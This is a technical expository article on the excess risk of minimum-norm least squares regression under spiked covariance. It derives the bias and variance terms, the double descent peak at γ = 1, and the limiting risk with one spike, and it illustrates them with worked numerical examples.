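# Test error of minimum-norm least squares under spiked covariance: bias, variance and overparameterisation

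## The minimum-norm estimator and the spiked covariance model

Minimum-norm least squares fits a linear regression when the data have more features than samples. Many coefficient vectors then reproduce the training labels exactly, and the method picks the shortest. Its test error depends heavily on how the features vary. Statisticians often study it under a spiked covariance, where the features vary equally in every direction except a few, along which they vary much more. Interest in the method grew in the late 2010s, when researchers saw that very large neural networks could fit their training data perfectly and still predict well. They then looked for the same behaviour in models simple enough to solve exactly.

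### Choosing among exact fits

The data consist of n samples, each with a vector xᵢ of d features and a label yᵢ = xᵢᵀβ + εᵢ, where β is the unknown true coefficient vector and the label noise εᵢ has mean zero and variance σ². The n × d matrix X has rows xᵢᵀ, and the vector y contains the labels. A least-squares fit is any vector b that minimises ‖y − Xb‖².

Let γ = d/n. When γ is below 1, there is normally one such b. When γ is above 1, the model is overparameterised. The system Xb = y then has n equations in d unknowns, and if the rows of X are linearly independent, its solutions form a flat set of dimension d − n. Adding any v with Xv = 0 to one solution gives another. All the solutions interpolate, meaning that they fit every training label exactly, including the noise. We therefore can't use training error to choose between them, even though their predictions for new points differ.

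Suppose one sample has two features, x = (1, 2), and response y = 5. An exact fit must satisfy b₁ + 2b₂ = 5. The points (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all lie on this line, with squared lengths 25, 10 and 5. The minimum-norm fit is (1, 2), the point on the line closest to the origin, because the line is perpendicular to x and (1, 2) is a multiple of x. The answer depends on the norm, since minimising |b₁| + |b₂| instead would give (0, 2.5). *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026) treats interpolators for general norms. From here on, the norm is Euclidean.

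The pseudoinverse X⁺ makes this selection for any matrix X. It is the unique matrix for which XX⁺X = X, X⁺XX⁺ = X⁺, and both XX⁺ and X⁺X are symmetric. Its most important property, according to Nicholas Higham's *What Is the Pseudoinverse of a Matrix* (2023), is that X⁺y has the smallest norm of all the vectors b that minimise ‖y − Xb‖. The minimum-norm estimator is therefore β̂ = X⁺y. In *Risk of the Least Squares Minimum Norm Estimator* (2019), Mahdaviyeh and Naulet trace this closed form to Penrose's *On best approximate solutions of linear matrix equations* (1956). With fewer features than samples, the estimator is ordinary least squares. With more features than samples and linearly independent rows, it equals Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, which is (1, 2) · 5/5 = (1, 2) in the example.

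The last formula also shows why β̂ is the shortest interpolator. In it, β̂ is a linear combination of the rows of X. Any other interpolator has the form β̂ + v with Xv = 0, so v is perpendicular to every row and hence to β̂. Pythagoras then gives ‖β̂ + v‖² = ‖β̂‖² + ‖v‖².

### Two other routes to the same solution

Ridge regression adds a penalty on length. It minimises (1/n)‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖² for some λ > 0, and this problem has a single solution even when d exceeds n. To compare it with β̂, write X in terms of its singular values, X = Σⱼ sⱼpⱼqⱼᵀ, where the pⱼ are orthonormal vectors in sample space and the qⱼ orthonormal vectors in feature space. Then

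β̂ = Σⱼ (pⱼᵀy / sⱼ) qⱼ,

with the sum over the nonzero sⱼ, an expansion that also appears in *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators* (2026). Ridge regression multiplies the j-th term by sⱼ²/(sⱼ² + nλ). Every one of these factors tends to 1 as λ goes to zero, and ridge puts nothing at all in the directions with Xv = 0, whatever the penalty. So the ridge solution converges to β̂, and for this reason Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, also call it the "ridgeless" estimator. In the example the ridge fit is 5/(5 + λ) times (1, 2). A penalty of 5 gives (0.5, 1), and a penalty of 0.05 gives roughly (0.99, 1.98).

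Gradient descent converges to β̂ without a penalty if it starts at b = 0 and repeats the update b ← b + tXᵀ(y − Xb), with a step size t no larger than one over the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX. Hastie and colleagues give a short proof. The step size guarantees convergence to some least-squares solution. Each update adds a combination of the rows of X, so the limit is also such a combination, and β̂ is the only least-squares solution of that form. After k steps the j-th term of the expansion carries the factor 1 − (1 − tsⱼ²)ᵏ, so directions with large singular values converge first.

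With t = 0.1, the first three updates in the example give (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1.5) and (0.875, 1.75), each halving the distance to (1, 2). The limit depends on the starting point. Starting from (2, −1), which is perpendicular to x, instead of zero, the same procedure converges to (3, 1), because the updates never change the component perpendicular to x.

Machine-learning researchers care about the estimator largely because the training algorithm produces a small-norm solution without an explicit penalty. The argument applies to neural networks only when the weights move so little in training that the network is nearly linear in them, the regime known as lazy training. Outside it, as Hastie and colleagues point out, a network learns its features and its regression function together, whereas the linear model takes the features as fixed.

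### Excess risk, null risk and the proportional limit

To judge β̂, draw a new point x₀ from the same distribution, with label y₀ = x₀ᵀβ + ε₀. The expected squared prediction error is σ² plus the expectation of (x₀ᵀβ̂ − x₀ᵀβ)². No method can remove the σ², so the second part, the excess risk, is the one to study. If the features have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, it equals

(β̂ − β)ᵀ Σ (β̂ − β),

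averaged over the label noise. An error in the coefficients costs more in a direction where the features vary more. This average has a bias part and a variance part. Hastie and colleagues hold X fixed in the definition, while Li and Sonthalia (2025), in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, average over X as well; the difference matters little in large problems, where the risk for a random X settles near a fixed number.

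The null risk, βᵀΣβ, is the excess risk of always predicting zero. Minimum-norm least squares can do worse than this. Hastie and colleagues show that when Σ is the identity and ‖β‖² is no larger than σ², its limiting risk exceeds the null risk at every γ above 1.

Suppose the true parameter in the small example is β = (3, 1) and the label has no noise, so that y = 3 + 2 = 5 as before. The estimate (1, 2) differs from β by (−2, 1). With Σ equal to the identity, the excess risk is 4 + 1 = 5, compared with a null risk of 9 + 1 = 10.

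Exact formulas for the risk are awkward at finite n and d, so theorists let both grow with d/n tending to a fixed γ. This proportional limit keeps the difficulty of having too few samples per feature, which the classical limit loses because it fixes d and sends d/n to zero. *On the Distribution of the Largest Eigenvalue in Principal Components Analysis* (Johnstone, 2001) gives an example with a 10 × 10 matrix of independent standard Gaussian entries. All the population variances were 1, yet the eigenvalues of the sample covariance ranged from 0.003 to 3.07. With the same population covariance, the nonzero sample eigenvalues still fill the whole interval from (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)² in the proportional limit.

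At finite n, Hastie and colleagues bound the gap between the actual bias and its asymptotic prediction by a constant times ‖β‖²/n^(1/7), with high probability. This rate is slow, and they expect the true one to be nearer n^(−1/2). Their theorem also requires the eigenvalues of Σ to stay bounded as d grows, which excludes some natural spikes.

### One direction that varies more than the rest

The simplest spiked covariance is

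Σ = I + ℓuuᵀ,

where u is a unit vector and ℓ > 0 is the spike strength. Features with this covariance are easy to generate: take a vector of d independent standard normal variables and add √ℓ·g·u, where g is one more standard normal variable for each sample. The variance along u is 1 + ℓ. In the d − 1 directions perpendicular to u, which make up the bulk, it is 1. The model extends to a few spikes by adding a term for each. Setting the bulk variance to 1 costs nothing, because dividing every feature by the same number leaves the minimum-norm predictions unchanged, provided β is rescaled to match.

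We also need the alignment a = (βᵀu)², the squared length of β's component along the spike direction u. It ranges from 0, when β is perpendicular to u, to ‖β‖², when β is parallel to u. The null risk becomes ‖β‖² + ℓa. In the small example with ℓ = 3 and the spike on the first feature, a = 9, the null risk is 10 + 27 = 37, and the error (−2, 1) contributes 4·4 + 1 = 17 to the test error. With the spike on the second feature, a = 1, the null risk is 13, and the same error contributes 8.

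That calculation holds the training sample fixed, so it captures only one of the spike's two effects. A strong spike makes errors along u add more to the test error, but it also spreads the training samples out along u. The samples then carry more information about β in that direction, so the estimator makes smaller errors there. Which effect is larger depends on ℓ, γ and a together.

Li and Sonthalia (2024), in *Generalization for Least Squares Regression with Simple Spiked Covariances*, note that the spike accounts for a fraction 1/d of the eigenvalues of Σ, so it does not change their limiting distribution. Any risk formula built from that distribution alone will miss the spike. Such a formula can be wrong because the term ℓa in the null risk does not shrink as d grows if β keeps a fixed share of its length along u.

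Johnstone introduced the model in the same 2001 paper, and Cai, Han and Pan (2017), in *Limiting Laws for Divergent Spiked Eigenvalues and Largest Non-spiked Eigenvalue*, credit him with the first version. His motivating data were 162 recordings of one speech sound, each reduced to 256 numbers. Three sample eigenvalues were much larger than the others, and he asked whether a few large population eigenvalues could make the rest larger too. They could not, because with three spikes and a flat bulk, the fourth sample eigenvalue tends to be smaller than the largest one from pure noise in three fewer variables. In the speech data the fourth eigenvalue was 3447, while noise alone would give a value above about 1768 only 1% of the time. The excess continued down to the twelfth eigenvalue, so the flat bulk was an idealisation even for the data that prompted the model.

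A spike in Σ produces a sample eigenvalue outside the bulk only when ℓ > √γ. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) collects the standard formulas, given here in the present notation. Above the threshold, the largest sample eigenvalue tends to (1 + ℓ)(1 + γ/ℓ), and the squared cosine between its eigenvector and u tends to (1 − γ/ℓ²)/(1 + γ/ℓ). For γ = 4 and ℓ = 8, the eigenvalue limit is 13.5, compared with a bulk edge of 9, and the squared cosine limit is 0.625. At or below the threshold, the cosine tends to zero and the leading sample eigenvector carries no information about u, but the null risk still contains ℓa.

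These papers use conflicting notation. Johnstone uses γ for n/p, the inverse of d/n, while Li and Sonthalia's 2025 paper uses γ for the spike strength ℓ and c for d/n.

### Where spikes come from

**Equicorrelated features.** If every feature has variance 1 and every pair has correlation ρ > 0, the top eigenvalue of Σ is 1 + (d − 1)ρ and all the others are 1 − ρ. Rescaling the bulk to 1 gives a spike along the all-ones direction with ℓ = dρ/(1 − ρ), which is about 111 for a thousand features with a correlation of only 0.1. Because ℓ grows in proportion to d, it violates the bounded-eigenvalue condition in Hastie and colleagues' general theorem, but Li and Sonthalia's 2025 analysis covers it.

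**Latent factors.** A few hidden variables often drive many measured ones, as when a few common factors move the returns on hundreds of assets. If each feature is a linear function of the hidden variables plus independent unit noise, then Σ = I + WWᵀ, where W holds the loadings, and each hidden variable contributes a spike. Hastie and colleagues show that when the label depends only on the hidden variables, β lies entirely in the span of the spikes, so high alignment between β and the spikes is a natural case.

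Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, analysed the first gradient step on the inner weights of a two-layer network. The step is nearly a rank-one matrix, and once the learning rate passes a threshold, it leaves a spike in the weights that aligns with the linear part of the target function. They saw the same effect in simulations of the hidden-layer features and stated it as a conjecture. Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, let the step size grow with n and proved that the feature matrix gains one or more spikes, with two for a step of order n^0.29. These networks match Σ = I + ℓuuᵀ only loosely, because their spike and bulk depend on the same inputs. Li and Sonthalia's 2024 model leaves out this dependence.

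## Bias and variance when the training inputs are held fixed

Hold the data matrix X fixed and let only the label noise vary. The excess risk then splits exactly into two terms, for any n and d. Substituting y = Xβ + ε into β̂ = X⁺y gives

β̂ − β = −Pβ + X⁺ε, with P = I − X⁺X.

The matrix X⁺X projects onto the row space of X, which is the span of the training inputs, so P projects onto the null space, the set of directions v with Xv = 0. The term −Pβ contains no noise, and X⁺ε has mean zero. Put both into (β̂ − β)ᵀΣ(β̂ − β), average over the noise, and the cross term vanishes. With Σ̂ = XᵀX/n for the sample covariance, the result is

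bias = βᵀPΣPβ and variance = (σ²/n)·Tr(Σ̂⁺Σ).

Hastie and colleagues state these identities as a lemma and call them standard. Mahdaviyeh and Naulet start from the same two identities in their analysis of spiked covariances. The "bias" is already squared, so the two terms add directly.

Bias measures the signal lost in directions absent from the training inputs. If the training inputs have no component along some direction, the labels carry no information about β in that direction, and the minimum-norm rule sets that component of β to zero. New inputs do have a component along it, so the predictions miss its contribution.

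Variance measures the effect of label noise on the fitted coefficients. In the singular-value expansion of β̂, noise adds pⱼᵀε/sⱼ to the coefficient along qⱼ, so the variance equals σ² times the sum of qⱼᵀΣqⱼ/sⱼ². A direction in which the training inputs vary only slightly has a small sⱼ, so its term can dominate the sum. The variance does not depend on the true coefficients, so Holzmüller (2020), in *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression*, treats it as the excess risk of a problem whose true function is zero.

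In the small example from the previous section, with x = (1, 2) and β = (3, 1), the null space is the line through (2, −1), and Pβ = (2, −1). The label in that example had no noise, so the errors of 5, 17 and 8 were all bias. Label noise adds a variance of σ²/5 without a spike, 0.32σ² with a spike of strength 3 on the first feature, and 0.68σ² with the same spike on the second.

The variance formula assumes that label errors are independent with equal variance. *Prediction Risk and Estimation Risk of the Ridgeless Least Squares Estimator* (Lee and Lee, 2023) allows the errors to have any covariance matrix Ω, which covers time series and clustered data. If rotating the samples among themselves leaves the distribution of X unchanged, as it does for independent Gaussian rows with mean zero, the expected variance depends on Ω only through its trace, and the average error variance Tr(Ω)/n replaces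 σ². Lee and Lee also predicted group wages from American census data, using 1,415 training groups and between 209 and 2,182 regressors. They added artificial noise with the same total variance but different degrees of clustering. The test error hardly changed with the clustering, especially once the regressors outnumbered the groups.

### Below γ = 1 the covariance cancels

With fewer features than samples and linearly independent columns, the null space contains only zero. P is then zero, and so is the bias. The variance does not depend on Σ either. To see why, write each input as x = Σ^(1/2)z, where z has identity covariance, and let Ŵ be the sample covariance of the z's. Then Σ̂ = Σ^(1/2)ŴΣ^(1/2), and

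Tr(Σ̂⁻¹Σ) = Tr(Σ^(−1/2)Ŵ⁻¹Σ^(−1/2)Σ) = Tr(Ŵ⁻¹).

Mourtada (2019) explains the algebra in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* by noting that an invertible linear change of the features leaves the set of linear functions unchanged. Ordinary least squares picks the best-fitting function in that set, so the change doesn't affect the fitted function. Below γ = 1, a spike of any strength and any alignment with β therefore has no effect on the risk.

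An argument by Mourtada also gives the size of the variance. Averaged over X, the variance equals σ² times the mean of x₀ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x₀ for a new input x₀. This quadratic form equals h/(1 − h), where h is the leverage x₀ would have if it joined the sample, meaning the rate at which its fitted value would change with its own label. The leverages of n + 1 points add up to d, so h averages d/(n + 1). If h stays close to that average, the variance is close to σ²d/(n + 1 − d), which tends to σ²γ/(1 − γ). Because h/(1 − h) is convex, uneven leverages can only increase the variance, so no input distribution has an expected variance below σ²d/(n − d + 1). Gaussian inputs come very close to this bound, with an expected variance of exactly σ²d/(n − d − 1).

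Hastie and colleagues quote the limit σ²γ/(1 − γ) for inputs of the form Σ^(1/2)z, where z has independent entries with finite fourth moments and the eigenvalues of Σ are bounded away from zero. They need no upper bound on the eigenvalues, so the limit also covers equicorrelated features, whose spike grows with d. The independence assumption is harder to drop. Mourtada warns that it gives the inputs a very particular geometry, and that when it fails, the limit is still a lower bound on the risk, but the risk may be higher.

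The cancellation fails above γ = 1, because many coefficient vectors then fit the data exactly and the units of the features determine which one is shortest. In the small example, doubling the first feature changes the input from (1, 2) to (2, 2) and the shortest fit from (1, 2) to (1.25, 1.25), which is (2.5, 1.25) in the original units.

### Above γ = 1 without a spike

Set Σ = I. The bias becomes ‖Pβ‖², the squared length of the part of β in the null space. For Gaussian features a symmetry argument finds its average in a few lines. Rotating feature space does not change the distribution of X, so the row space is an n-dimensional subspace that points in no preferred direction. The average share of a vector's squared length that falls inside it must then be the same for every vector. Take the d coordinate vectors: their squared lengths inside the row space always add up to the trace of X⁺X,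 which is n. Each one therefore averages n/d, and

expected bias = ‖β‖²(1 − n/d), which tends to ‖β‖²(1 − 1/γ).

With a spike, the row space tends to align more closely with u. This breaks the symmetry that the argument relies on, so the spiked risk needs a different derivation.

For the variance, the trace is that of (XXᵀ)⁻¹, an n × n matrix. Its i-th diagonal entry is one over the squared distance from training input i to the span of the other n − 1 inputs. For Gaussian features this squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution with d − n + 1 degrees of freedom, and the mean of its reciprocal is 1/(d − n − 1). Adding up n such entries gives

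expected variance = σ²n/(d − n − 1), which tends to σ²/(γ − 1).

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) prove both finite-sample formulas this way in *Two models of double descent for weak features*. Hastie and colleagues show that the limits hold without Gaussian features if the entries of X are independent, with mean zero, variance one and a finite moment of some order above four.

Bias rises with γ because n samples span only n directions. As d grows, those directions make up a smaller part of the space, so the estimator recovers a smaller share of β. With ten features per sample, it loses 90% of ‖β‖² on average.

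The falling variance is less intuitive, since all these estimators fit the noise exactly. To fit the error in label i without changing the other fits, β̂ has to move along the part of input i that is perpendicular to all the other inputs. With 100 samples and 102 features, the squared length of that part averages 3. With 1,000 features it averages 901, so β̂ can move much less. Hastie and colleagues make the same point in terms of the norm. With more columns in X, the solution can spread over them and become shorter, and in this sense extra features regularise the fit. They find that the solution's expected squared length tends to ‖β‖²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1), which decreases throughout γ > 1.

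Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, describes the difference in information-theoretic terms. Every interpolator stores the same amount of label noise, so that amount cannot separate good interpolators from bad ones. They differ in how much the prediction at a new input changes from one training sample to another. For minimum-norm least squares, Nikolaou identifies this quantity with the variance term.

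Holzmüller shows that, for any invertible Σ and under weak conditions on the features, the expected variance above the threshold is at least σ²n/(d + 1 − n). This bound tends to σ²/(γ − 1), the limiting variance in the isotropic case, so no choice of covariance, spiked or not, can give a lower limiting variance.

### The peak at γ = 1

Both variance formulas diverge at γ = 1. When d = n, there is normally exactly one coefficient vector that fits the data, β̂ = X⁻¹y, so the minimum-norm rule has no effect. This vector must fit the noise exactly, even along directions in which the inputs barely vary. The squared distance from each input to the span of the others is only about 1, and often much less. For Gaussian features, Belkin and colleagues find that the expected risk is infinite at d = n − 1, n and n + 1. The variance given X is finite with probability one, but nearly singular matrices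 are common enough to make its average over X infinite.

The eigenvalues of Σ̂ lead to the same conclusion. Without a spike and for γ above 1, the variance is σ² times the average of the reciprocals of the nonzero eigenvalues. The smallest nonzero eigenvalue tends to (1 − √γ)², which is 0.0024 at γ = 1.1, 0.17 at γ = 2 and 4.7 at γ = 10. *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (McKelvey, 2023) likewise uses the smallest singular value of the data matrix to explain the position of the peak and the shape of the curve around it.

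The peak also occurs when the feature coordinates are dependent. Holzmüller's lower bound equals nσ² at d = n and holds whenever the feature matrix has full rank with probability one and the features have a finite, invertible second-moment matrix. Random deep networks with analytic activations such as tanh or GELU meet these conditions when the raw inputs have a density, and random Fourier features and polynomial kernels also qualify. Better feature design therefore cannot remove the peak when the labels are noisy and the fit has no penalty.

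Without noise (σ² = 0), if the model includes every relevant feature, the risk is zero up to γ = 1 and then rises as ‖β‖²(1 − 1/γ), with no peak. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, accordingly attributes double descent largely to the variance term and describes it as consistent with the usual division into bias and variance.

### The second descent

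Double descent is the name for a test-error curve that falls, rises to a peak near the point where the model can first fit its training data exactly, and then falls again. In the model without a spike the initial fall is missing. Below γ = 1 the risk only rises, and the descent comes after the peak, where the risk is

R(γ) = ‖β‖²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1).

Whether R keeps falling as γ grows depends on the signal-to-noise ratio. The derivative of R is ‖β‖²/γ² − σ²/(γ − 1)², which is zero when (γ − 1)/γ = σ/‖β‖. This equation has a solution above 1 only if ‖β‖² > σ². The solution is γ = ‖β‖/(‖β‖ − σ), which Hastie and colleagues identify as a local minimum. The risk there is 2σ‖β‖ − σ², which is lower than the null risk by (‖β‖ − σ)². Past the minimum, bias grows faster than variance shrinks, so R rises towards the null risk from below. If ‖β‖² ≤ σ², R has no minimum and keeps falling towards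 the null risk.

The table uses σ² = 1. Its bias and variance columns are for ‖β‖² = 4, where the local minimum is at γ = 2 and the null risk is 4. The fifth column gives the exact Gaussian average for 100 samples, and the last gives the limiting risk for a weaker signal, ‖β‖² = 1, whose null risk is 1.

| γ | Bias | Variance | Excess risk | Exact average, n = 100 | Excess risk, ‖β‖² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
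| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.02 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.36 | 10 | 10.36 | 11.47 | 10.09 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3.01 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 0.11 | 3.71 | 3.71 | 1.01 |

With 100 samples, the limiting risk is accurate to about 2% or better, except near the peak, where it is about 10% too low. For the stronger signal, minimum-norm least squares has lower risk than the zero predictor when γ is below 0.8 or above 4/3. Its lowest overparameterised risk is 3, the same as that of ordinary least squares at γ = 0.75, and its risk is lowest overall as γ approaches 0.

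The formula also implies that collecting more data can increase the excess risk. With d fixed at 200, increasing the number of samples from 100 to 182 lowers γ from 2 to about 1.1 and raises the excess risk from 3 to more than 10. The risk comes down only with still more data, reaching 1 at 400 samples.

### When added features carry signal

The comparisons across γ keep ‖β‖² fixed while d changes, so each new value of d is a different problem. In practice an analyst is usually estimating one true function and decides how many features to use. Belkin and colleagues model this choice with a fixed pool of independent Gaussian features, of which the regression uses a random subset. The omitted features act as extra label noise, because they affect the labels and are independent of the included features, so the peak appears even when the labels are noiseless. Adding a feature now has a benefit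 as well as a drawback, since it moves some signal out of the noise.

One example in the paper has 100 features, 40 samples, ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.04. The excess risk is 1 with no features, about 1.7 with 20, and infinite on average with 39, 40 or 41. With all 100 it is about 0.63, the lowest value. In general, using all the features is best whenever ‖β‖²/σ² is above a threshold, about 1.7 here.

The overparameterised fit has that advantage only when many features are useful and the analyst cannot tell which ones. Belkin and colleagues also consider an analyst who knows which coefficients are largest and adds the features in that order. If the squared coefficients decrease as 1/j² and the other settings stay the same, their formula gives an excess risk of about 0.08 with the best 14 features, roughly an eighth of the risk with all 100.

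Two recent papers derive the same curve in other settings. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) takes the noise-free model that Belkin and colleagues solved, whose features are Fourier components, and extends its finite-sample and limiting formulas to noisy data. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) proves the two-branch result for independent Gaussian features, then relaxes the Gaussian assumption. It notes that such white-noise features are rarely useful in practice.

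## The asymptotic risk with one spike, derived

Without a spike, rotational symmetry gives every direction the same expected share, n/d, of the row space of X. A spike makes the row space lean towards u, and the main task is to find out how far. For Σ = I + ℓuuᵀ and γ above 1, the excess risk turns out to tend to

(1 − 1/γ)[‖β‖² − a + aγ²(1 + ℓ)/(γ + ℓ)²] + σ²/(γ − 1).

The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. For γ < 1 the limit is σ²γ/(1 − γ), with or without a spike. The derivation below uses Gaussian features and large-n approximations. Several papers prove the same limit under other assumptions.

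This section uses one example throughout, with γ = 10, ℓ = 8, β = u and σ² = 1. There are ten features per sample, and the variance along the spike is 9. The signal lies entirely along the spike, so the alignment a is 1 and the null risk is 9.

### The learned fraction and the implicit ridge

Use the eigenvectors of Σ as coordinate axes, and let λᵢ be the variance along the i-th. Column i of X is then √λᵢ·zᵢ, where zᵢ is a vector of n independent standard normal variables. When the labels have no noise, β̂ = X⁺Xβ. The off-diagonal entries of X⁺X average zero, because flipping the sign of one feature flips their sign and leaves the distribution of X unchanged. On average, then, the estimator recovers a share Lᵢ of the coefficient βᵢ, where Lᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of X⁺X:

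Lᵢ = λᵢ zᵢᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹zᵢ.

This is awkward to evaluate, because zᵢ also appears inside XXᵀ. Let Kᵢ be the same matrix computed without feature i, so that XXᵀ = Kᵢ + λᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after a rank-one change, and here it yields

Lᵢ = λᵢqᵢ/(1 + λᵢqᵢ), with qᵢ = zᵢᵀKᵢ⁻¹zᵢ.

Now zᵢ is independent of Kᵢ, so for large n the number qᵢ is close to the trace of Kᵢ⁻¹. Leaving out one feature among d hardly changes that trace, so the qᵢ are all close to one common value. Call it 1/κ. Then

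Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ).

This is the learned fraction, and κ is called the implicit ridge because of how ridge regression behaves. Given unlimited data and a penalty κ, ridge regression would multiply each coefficient by exactly λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ). Interpolation applies no penalty, but with only n samples it shrinks the coefficients by the same factor on average.

The value of κ follows from counting dimensions. X⁺X projects onto an n-dimensional space, so its diagonal entries add up to n:

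Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) = n.

We can read this equation as dividing n units of learning, one per sample, among d directions, with at most one unit for each. Without a spike the equation is d/(1 + κ) = n, so κ = γ − 1. That agrees with the variance found earlier for Σ = I, because the trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹ tends to 1/(γ − 1). A spike changes only one term in the sum, and that term lies between 0 and 1 while the total is n, so the limit of κ is still γ − 1. With 100 samples, 1,000 features and ℓ = 8, the solution is κ = 9.04 instead of 9.

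Putting κ = γ − 1 into the learned fraction gives

L = 1/γ in the bulk and L = (1 + ℓ)/(γ + ℓ) along the spike.

In the example the estimator learns 9/18, or half, of the coefficient along u. It learns a tenth of any coefficient in the bulk.

The length of the estimator depends on the same fraction. In the notation used here, Hastie and colleagues find that ‖β̂‖² tends to Σᵢ Lᵢβᵢ² + σ²/κ. In the example, the signal contributes 0.5 and the noise 0.111, for a total of 0.611, compared with ‖β‖² = 1.

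### From learned fractions to test error

The learned fractions describe the average of β̂ᵢ. The test error also depends on how much β̂ᵢ fluctuates around Lᵢβᵢ from one training set to another. Let E be the total expected squared error on a new point, which is the excess risk plus σ². The fluctuation has variance

Lᵢ²E/(nλᵢ).

Suppose we estimated coefficient i alone, from n samples with label noise of variance E. The estimate would have variance E/(nλᵢ), and multiplying the estimate by Lᵢ would give the expression above. E exceeds σ² because the signal that the estimator fails to learn in the other directions acts as extra label noise.

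E can be estimated by predicting each training label from a fit to the other n − 1 samples. By a standard leave-one-out formula, the error on label j is the j-th entry of (XXᵀ)⁻¹y divided by the j-th diagonal entry of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. These diagonal entries are all close to their average, 1/(nκ), so the error is about nκ times the j-th entry of (XXᵀ)⁻¹y. Each error is on a sample that the fit did not use, so the mean square of the n errors is close to E, and ‖(XXᵀ)⁻¹y‖² is therefore close to E/(nκ²).

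Separating out feature i as before gives

β̂ᵢ = Lᵢβᵢ + √λᵢ · zᵢᵀKᵢ⁻¹rᵢ/(1 + λᵢqᵢ),

where rᵢ is the label vector with the contribution of feature i removed. Since zᵢ is independent of Kᵢ⁻¹rᵢ, the last term has mean zero and variance λᵢ‖Kᵢ⁻¹rᵢ‖²/(1 + λᵢ/κ)². Substituting E/(nκ²) for the squared norm gives Lᵢ²E/(nλᵢ). The substitution fails for a direction that holds a large part of the signal, such as u in the example, because removing that feature changes the test error. The fluctuation along any one direction adds only a term of order 1/n to the total, though, so a few exceptions do not affect the limit.

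An error in coefficient i costs λᵢ times its square. Adding up the shrinkage and the fluctuations gives an equation with E on both sides:

E = σ² + Σᵢ(1 − Lᵢ)²λᵢβᵢ² + E·ΣᵢLᵢ²/n.

Solving for E gives the general formula,

excess risk + σ² = [Σᵢ(1 − Lᵢ)²λᵢβᵢ² + σ²] / (1 − ΣᵢLᵢ²/n).

With one spike, ΣᵢLᵢ²/n tends to d/(nγ²) = 1/γ, because the spike adds at most 1/n. The numerator is the sum of (1 − 1/γ)²(‖β‖² − a) from the bulk, a(1 + ℓ)(γ − 1)²/(γ + ℓ)² from the spike, and σ². Dividing by 1 − 1/γ and subtracting σ² gives the limit stated at the start of the section.

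In the example, the estimator misses half of a coefficient of 1 along a direction with variance 9, which contributes 9/4 = 2.25. Adding σ² = 1 and dividing by 0.9 gives a total error of 3.611. The excess risk is therefore 2.611, of which 2.5 is bias and 0.111 is variance. With the same β and no spike, the excess risk would be 1.011 and the null risk 1, so the spike raises both the error and the null risk.

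The bias is 2.5, of which 2.25 comes from the error along the spike. The estimator must also fit the labels exactly, so it assigns the unlearned half of the signal to bulk features that happen to correlate with the spike in the training sample. Those coefficients are wrong and add the remaining 0.25 on new data.

### A direct check on the bias

When β = u, the bias does not need the formula for E. The earlier identity, bias = βᵀPΣPβ, becomes ‖Pu‖² + ℓ(uᵀPu)², where P is the projection onto the null space of X. A projection satisfies ‖Pu‖² = uᵀPu, and uᵀPu is one minus the learned fraction along the spike. So

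bias = (1 − L) + ℓ(1 − L)²,

which is 0.5 + 8 · 0.25 = 2.5 in the example. Substituting L = (1 + ℓ)/(γ + ℓ) gives γ(γ − 1)(1 + ℓ)/(γ + ℓ)², as the general formula does for a = ‖β‖² = 1.

This identity holds for each training set, with L as the fraction learned from that set, so we can also use it to check the limit's accuracy at finite size. For Gaussian features, q for the spike is distributed as a ratio of two independent chi-squared variables, with n degrees of freedom in the numerator and d − n in the denominator. With 100 samples and 1,000 features, the average bias is about 2.53 and the average variance about 0.113. The average excess risk is therefore about 2.64, and the limit of 2.61 is about 1% too low.

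### Why the eigenvalue distribution alone misses the spike

Hastie and colleagues state their general theorem in terms of two distributions over the eigenvalues of Σ. The first, H, gives every eigenvalue the same weight, 1/d. The second, G, weights each eigenvalue by the share of ‖β‖² that lies along its eigenvector. They define a constant c₀ by

1 − 1/γ = ∫ 1/(1 + c₀γs) dH(s),

and their limiting bias is

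‖β‖² {1 + γc₀ · ∫ s²/(1 + c₀γs)² dH / ∫ s/(1 + c₀γs)² dH} · ∫ s/(1 + c₀γs)² dG.

Substituting κ = 1/(c₀γ) turns the definition of c₀ into the budget equation for κ. The factor in braces becomes 1/(1 − ΣᵢLᵢ²/n), and ‖β‖² times the last integral becomes Σᵢ(1 − Lᵢ)²λᵢβᵢ². The two expressions for the bias are therefore equal for any covariance.

H enters only through κ and the factor in braces. Both depend on sums over all d directions, to which any one direction contributes almost nothing. As d grows, H tends to a point mass at 1, which is why Li and Sonthalia warned in 2024 that the limiting spectrum misses the spike. The spike therefore affects the limiting risk only through G, which puts weight a/‖β‖² on the eigenvalue 1 + ℓ. This weight stays fixed as d grows if β keeps a fixed share of its length along u.

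In the example, H tends to a point mass at 1, while G is a point mass at 9. With c₀γ = 1/9, the factor in braces is 10/9 and the integral over G is 9/(1 + 1)² = 2.25, so their product is 2.5.

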